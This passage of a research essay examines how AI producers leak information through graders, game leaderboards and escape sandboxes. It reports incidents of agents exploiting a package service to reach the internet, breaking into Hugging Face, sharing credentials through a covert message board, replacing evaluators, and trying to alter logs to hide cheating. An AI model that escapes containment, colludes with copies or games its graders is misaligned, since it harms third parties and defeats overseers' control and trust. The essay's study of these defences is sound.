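The danger of these extra bits depends on whether the users combine the answers. Suppose they ask T questions, draw a new random menu for each, and act on each answer separately. The chance that a harmful option appears is then at most T × M × d. For 100 questions with 10 bits each and a d of one in a million, that is about 10 per cent. But if the answers are parts of one design or message, the users have to count every combination, as with the two 5-bit answers that together select one of 1,024 options. A hundred 10-bit answers have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations,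 so the bound is useless unless a random combination has less than a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of being harmful.

### Scores as a channel back to the producer

Information also flows from the grader to the producer. Even a fully isolated grader usually reports a score, and a producer that submits many candidates can use the scores to learn about the hidden data. A test with 1,000 items has 1,001 possible scores, so each score can reveal nearly 10 bits, while a pass-or-fail result can reveal at most one. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning competition, acknowledged this risk after reporting about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024.

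Feedback of this kind doesn't change the grader, so selection stays pure. The scores become misleading because the producer adapts its later candidates to the particular items in the test. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. For a test of yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits many sets of random answers and combines the ones that happened to score above average. With k submissions and n items, the combined answers can beat chance on the test by an amount proportional to √(k / n), but they do no better than chance on new questions. In a simulation in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015), this attack raised the score on a 1,000-item test from 50 to 80 per cent within 1,000 submissions.

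Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder mechanism, reports a new score only if it beats the producer's previous best by more than a margin η, and rounds it to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the reported score can improve only about 1/η times, however many candidates the producer submits. Blum and Hardt use this to bound the number of bits in the whole series of reports. With an η of 0.1 and 1,000 submissions, their formula gives about 183 bits, compared with nearly 10,000 for full scores on a test with 1,000 items.

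A larger margin leaks less information but makes the scores less precise. With the best choice of η, the reported score is very likely to be within a constant multiple of (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) of the true quality of the best candidate so far. Because k appears only inside the logarithm, extra submissions add little error. But because of the cube root, greater precision requires many more items. Zheng estimates about 1,000 for a precision of 0.1 and about a million for 0.01.

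The Ladder's protection also weakens if one participant has several accounts. Zheng points out that someone who opens a new account for each submission learns as much as they would from an ordinary leaderboard. A group of AI agents that share their scores would have the same advantage, unless the grader compares every submission with the group's best score.

Detailed feedback creates a similar problem, because a candidate can set a record in many ways. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks that each covered several tasks (*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, 2026). In one version, the attacker learned a candidate's overall score only if it set a new record. On average, the final candidate ranked first on the reused test but not on held-out data in 48.5 per cent of trials. In the other version, the attacker saw a candidate's score on each task unless an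 earlier candidate was at least as good on every task and better on one. The rate rose to 95.2 per cent.

A producer can also exploit feedback without being told to. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) asked three frontier models to speed up programs for graphics processors over 10 to 15 rounds, keeping a new version only if it scored higher. The models received detailed speed measurements, but none for a held-out configuration that Gallego tested at the end. Of the 53 final programs that clearly improved on the original, 16 failed to show a similar improvement on the held-out configuration, two of them only because the hardware left no room for improvement. Another ran eight times as fast as the original on the measured configurations but 10 per cent slower on the held-out one, because the model had optimised only the case that the feedback covered.

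Gallego also calculated how many configurations a test would need to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that ten rounds of feedback had not inflated the score by more than a tenth of its range. It would need about 530 if the grader reported only which version was better and about 67,000 if it reported the detailed measurements, whereas the actual tests typically used three.

Ordinary development seems to cause less overfitting than these results might suggest. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt's possible explanation is that developers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. Allouah and Duchi warn that this explanation may not hold when developers follow many separate scores.

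### Short messages with large effects

A limit in bits caps the number of answers an oracle can choose from. The harm a choice can do also depends on what those answers are, how readers respond to the one chosen, and what is at stake.

Security researchers faced a similar problem when they measured covert channels by capacity, the rate at which a channel can carry information in the long run. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a channel in which the first bit takes one clock tick, the second two, the third four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the long-run rate is zero, but the channel still delivers 4 bits without error in 15 ticks, enough to identify one of 16 people. Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a "small message criterion", which specifies the length, accuracy and speed of leaked messages that the system can tolerate.

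*Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly separates systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from those that only a continuous, high-rate leak would. An oracle that could get itself released with one short message belongs to the first group. Its users need to limit the total amount of information it can send, because slowing down its answers would not make it safe.

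A single bit can have a large effect if the reader has already prepared to act on it. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* argues that one bit of knowledge can give someone arbitrarily large control over an outcome, but only if the world is already set up to allow it. Suppose the company has a 500-page plan to reorganise all its warehouses and will carry it out if the oracle answers yes. The oracle didn't write any of the plan, but its one bit determines whether the whole plan takes effect. If the company would respond to a yes by trying the plan in one warehouse first, the same bit would have a much smaller effect.

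The stakes determine how much risk is acceptable. If d is one in a million and a hostile oracle has 10 bits of choice, it has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a harmful option. On average, its advice is worth taking only if the harm would be less than about 1,000 times the benefit. A bad warehouse layout would probably meet this condition because the company can change it back, but a newly designed microbe that could spread outside the laboratory might not.

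## How the protections fare against more capable systems

Some of the protections described so far depend on quantities that a more capable system can't change. The risk from a menu of random options, for instance, depends on the menu's length and the share of such options that would be harmful, however intelligent the oracle is. Other protections assume that the producer can't find, know or arrange something, which may be true of one generation of models but not the next. For example, read-only files protect a grader only as long as no candidate finds a way around the permissions.

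| Protection | What the guarantee depends on | Can a more capable producer weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| List or random menu of answers | How many answers there are, and what share would cause harm | No |
| Random hash rule for outputs | How many dangerous outputs exist | No |
| Sound proof checker | The rules of the proof system | No |
| Ladder leaderboard | How many different scores it can report | Only by using several accounts |
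| File permissions, sandboxes and separate graders | No usable fault in the software that enforces the boundary | Yes |
| Hidden tests | The producer can't obtain or predict them | Yes |
| Question split among several oracles | The oracles don't coordinate | Yes |
| Episodic reward | The system doesn't care what happens after the episode | Possibly |
| Human or model judge | The producer can't find what misleads the judge | Yes |

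A proof checker that releases one bit limits an AI to one bit only if nothing else leaves the sandbox. A more capable AI can't send more than one bit through the checker, but it may be able to get information out another way. Narrow channels still help, because if the sandbox holds, users don't have to resist whatever the AI might write to persuade them.

### Sandboxes without usable faults

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, and between 11 and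 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI had repaired the same service days earlier. Agents had taken control of it in late June, and their heavy use caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI blocked the faults it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents got out through a different fault.

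OpenAI concluded that developers should use several independent controls and never rely on a single one. The benefit depends heavily on how independent the controls are. Three controls that each fail 1 per cent of the time all fail together one time in a million if their failures are unrelated, but the figure may be closer to 1 per cent if one fault opens a way around all three. In July, one agent took over the virtual machine around its sandbox. Separate network controls then stopped it from reaching the internet, but it got past them through the package service.

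Other incidents in 2026 involved misconfigured environments rather than new sandbox faults. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate review of recent internal evaluations, in which the company found no case of a model breaking out of its own sandbox to reach outside resources, but did find misconfigurations that models had used.

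In a third kind of case, the evaluators granted the access themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access on while it tested Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic judged the effects of these cases to be minimal.

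A stronger sandbox would have helped only OpenAI, since the other evaluators had left a way out, by mistake or on purpose. Configuration mistakes are easier to fix than unknown faults, but they become more dangerous as models improve, because a persistent agent is more likely to notice an open connection and can do more with it. After its own incident, AISI (2026) argued that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

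AISI's own tests show more clearly how quickly models are getting better at finding faults. In April 2026, a model completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI then built Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) adds that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168.

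The models had some advantages. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A company network also has far more services to attack than a sandbox built for a single task, so the result doesn't show whether the same models could escape from a small virtual machine with no network connection. But the models found a way in every time, even though the designers had tried to leave none and security specialists had reviewed their work.

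Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on challenges that involve finding new flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". A well-made sandbox may be as hard to break as the Elite challenges are to solve, but its owner can't easily check that it is.

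### Producers that know how they are graded

Hidden tests work only if the producer can't find out what they contain or how the grader uses them. This is hard to ensure with benchmarks because their developers usually publish the tasks and much of the grading code. Houlamy and colleagues point out that a model may have seen this material in training or may find it on a website it is allowed to visit.

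Evaluators have already caught models using what they learned about a grader. NIST cites METR's findings that models often raised their scores by changing the tests or scoring code, or by finding the answer the grader used to check their work. Houlamy and colleagues describe two of METR's cases. In one, a model retrieved an answer the scorer had already calculated. In the other, a model replaced the evaluator with a program that accepts every submission.

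NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood what the evaluator wanted. This definition suits measurement because the score is wrong regardless. Cheating also makes comparisons unfair, because when a loophole is open to every model, those that solve the task as intended score lower than those that exploit it.

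A thorough search can find loopholes in most benchmarks. Houlamy and colleagues cite BenchJack, an automated auditor that reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving their tasks. After a round of repairs, it still found working exploits in two of them. Its developers blamed basic design choices, such as letting the agent and the grader share an environment, and recommended redesigning the benchmarks.

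Models can also reason about a grader that they can't read. OpenAI found that agents in the July evaluations sometimes tried to erase or alter the record of their work to hide from the grader that they had found the answer by cheating. None of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors received. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

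Evaluators can rely less on secrecy if they choose the tests at random after the producer has finished. Suppose a grader draws 20 inputs from a pool of a million. A program that has memorised the right answers to half of the pool, and gets the rest wrong, has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing all 20 tests, even if its producer has read every line of the grading code. Random selection is weaker against small defects, since a program that is right on 99 per cent of inputs will pass 82 per cent of the time. It also can't fix a weak criterion, because a producer that knows what kind of inputs to expect can neglect everything else.

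### Visible tests and longer tasks

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's success on visible tests overstates the quality of its work. Its 30 large programming tasks range from a program that reads a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Agents receive a written specification and a set of visible tests, and can revise their program repeatedly. Each visible test covers one feature, and the held-out tests combine the same features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query.

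The measure is the share of visible tests that a program passes minus the share of held-out tests it passes. A program that passes 98 per cent of the visible tests and 55 per cent of the held-out ones has a gap of 43 points. A program that meets the specification should have no gap, because the held-out tests add no new requirements.

All the models scored close to full marks on the visible tests, so those scores barely distinguished good programs from bad ones. The gaps varied widely and were smaller for stronger models, although even the strongest had one. Zhao and colleagues measured strength by performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is only a rough guide to programming ability.

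The gap between the worst tenth of runs and the rest grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Some short tasks have features that interact in complicated ways, and some long ones divide neatly into parts.

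Zhao and colleagues call the difference a "reward hacking gap", but it also includes honest failures. One agent clearly cheated by submitting a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, but an agent that builds each feature properly and fails to make them work together may have run into a hard problem. The reason matters little when selecting a program, because the one with the best visible score may be poor either way.

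As agents spent more steps revising their programs, the typical gap stayed above zero, and the worst gaps often grew. The choice of search method affected the gap, but no method was consistently safer. Keeping the version with the best visible score led to the largest gap for OpenAI's Codex, but for OpenCode, an open-source agent, it led to a smaller gap than a branching search did.

The finding about model strength seems to conflict with *ImpossibleBench*, where, as NIST notes, more capable models generally cheated more. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Models can't pass *ImpossibleBench* honestly, so extra ability can only help them cheat, while in *SpecBench* it also helps them do the work. If tasks stayed the same, better models might close much of the gap, but developers tend to give them longer tasks, which widens it again.

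OpenAI's incident fits this explanation. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in the notes they left for one another. The longer an agent was allowed to work, the more likely it was to leave or read such notes.

### Notes passed between separate runs

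Those notes broke another assumption, that agents in separate runs can't work together. OpenAI gave each run its own container, but all the containers could use the same package service. In May 2026, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found this and similar notes and began to add their own. OpenAI had given them shared login details with write access to the service, so they didn't need to exploit a fault.

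OpenAI removed the shared login in early July, but agents soon found another way to leave messages in the same service. They then sorted messages by topic, addressed them to particular agents, shared tools, and settled conflicts between their actions. When one agent found exposed Hugging Face login details, it posted them for the others to use.

This is a real example of outputs that are limited individually but not collectively. To see how much sharing can matter, suppose that each of 1,000 runs has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent, whether or not they communicate. On average, one run gets out if they can't communicate, but if they can, the first to succeed may pass its method to all the runs that are still working or start later. Each run may also contribute only part of a method, so 1,000 runs that share their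 findings might get out even if none of them could do so alone.

The package service was a storage channel that nobody had counted toward the available bandwidth. Evaluators can close such channels by giving each run its own copy of every service and deleting the copy afterwards. This wouldn't stop the cooperation that worried the designers of low-bandwidth oracles, in which each oracle predicts what the others will do without receiving a message. The July agents communicated, so the incident provides little evidence about whether models can coordinate without communicating.

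Anthropic found no coordination in its four incidents. Each involved a single instance of Claude working alone, although seven runs were affected in total. The two companies' agents had different training and different opportunities to coordinate, since OpenAI's shared a place to leave messages. OpenAI teaches its models to divide up work using an official collaboration tool, and it believes this habit carried over to settings without the tool. In one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

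### Concern that ends with the episode

An episodic reward protects users only if the system's goals don't extend beyond the episode. Developers can't set this directly, so they have to look for evidence of it in the system's behaviour.

Anthropic's assessment supports the assumption. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for other aims to appear, but Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempts to evade oversight. In some cases the models tried to stop. Anthropic attributed the harm to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Mythos 5, for example, kept concluding that the real internet was a simulation.

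The evidence from OpenAI is harder to interpret. An agent that posts login details for others to use helps runs whose rewards it will never receive. We would expect this if it cared about its copies' rewards as well as its own, the possibility Hubinger raised during Armstrong's contest. But an agent might also post because it hopes for a useful reply before its own run ends, or because sharing information had been rewarded in training. OpenAI's explanation is closest to the last of these.

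These explanations lead to different predictions. An agent that hopes for a reply should stop posting when its run is nearly over, while one that acts from habit or cares about its copies should continue. To separate habit from concern for copies, researchers could offer agents a new way to help later runs that looks nothing like the collaboration they were trained on. An agent acting from habit would probably ignore it.

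The incident also shows that behaviour can spread across episodes even if no agent cares about later ones. Files left in the package service outlasted the runs that created them. An agent that found a useful note could earn a higher reward in its own episode, and training would then reinforce looking for notes. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the July message board had been trained while the earlier board existed. Episodic rewards therefore need to be paired with an environment in which nothing one run writes survives for the next to read.

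### What defenders gain

Defenders can use capable models too, and they have some advantages over attackers. They can read all of their own code, make a sandbox as small as the task allows, and look for faults before anyone else has access. If an attack on AISI's network costs $168, the network's owner can also afford to run it many times and repair the faults it finds. OpenAI now plans to have its own models test its research environments regularly. Formal proofs, like those Claude wrote for open-source libraries, go further than testing because a valid proof rules out a class of faults however capable the attacker is.

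Defenders don't always need the strongest model. Zeng and colleagues had a weaker model repair graders. Claude Opus 5 had been able to cheat on 295 tasks without help, but after the repairs it failed to cheat on 201 of them in all three of its attempts. Attackers that could read the grading code still often succeeded.

Models can also monitor other models. Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks an action if an agent appears to be trying to escape from a test environment. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Both companies worked out what to look for after their incidents, so the next failure may be harder to recognise. Like a grader, a monitor that reads text can be misled by it. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident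 because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

Newer models also seem less likely to try to break out, even though they are better at it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within security boundaries and the limits of its task more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol did. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

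Reducing a producer's rate of misbehaviour lowers risk less when it generates many candidates. If it misbehaves in 30 per cent of runs, the chance that it does so at least once in 16 independent runs is 99.7 per cent. To bring that chance below 1 per cent, the rate per run would have to fall to about 0.06 per cent. Anthropic designed the simulation to provoke misbehaviour, so ordinary rates should be much lower, but evaluators who run thousands of candidates need them to be extremely low.

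### Measuring which side gains faster

Most current tests change only the attacker or only the defence. AISI's network stayed the same while the attacking models improved, so its results measure how fast attackers gain against a fixed defence. A fairer test would first give defenders the newest model and a fixed budget to find and repair faults, then let the same model attack with an equal budget. Researchers could repeat this with each new generation of models. If attacks succeeded less often each time, defenders would be gaining faster than attackers.

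It would also help to know whether the faults in a given sandbox run out. The sandbox may be close to secure if each new model finds fewer faults than the last, even with more time to search. But if each model finds faults that all earlier ones missed, as in OpenAI's package service, repairs secure the sandbox only temporarily. Faults are more likely to run out in small sandboxes with few services, which researchers could test by removing services one at a time.

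For graders, the most useful measurement would be the gap between scores on visible and held-out tests, using the longest tasks that developers give each generation of models. A gap that shrinks on old tasks but stays constant on new ones would mean that improvements in the models only offset the added difficulty of the tasks.

Incident counts could eventually show the trend outside the laboratory, but they are hard to compare. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four. A later search of about 481 million found the same four and nothing else of similar severity. Dividing four by 481 million would give a very low rate, but the total includes many kinds of run that may have had no way to reach the internet. A meaningful rate would count only runs in which the model had an opportunity to get out. Developers would also have to estimate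 how many incidents their searches miss, for example by planting known cases and checking how many the search finds.
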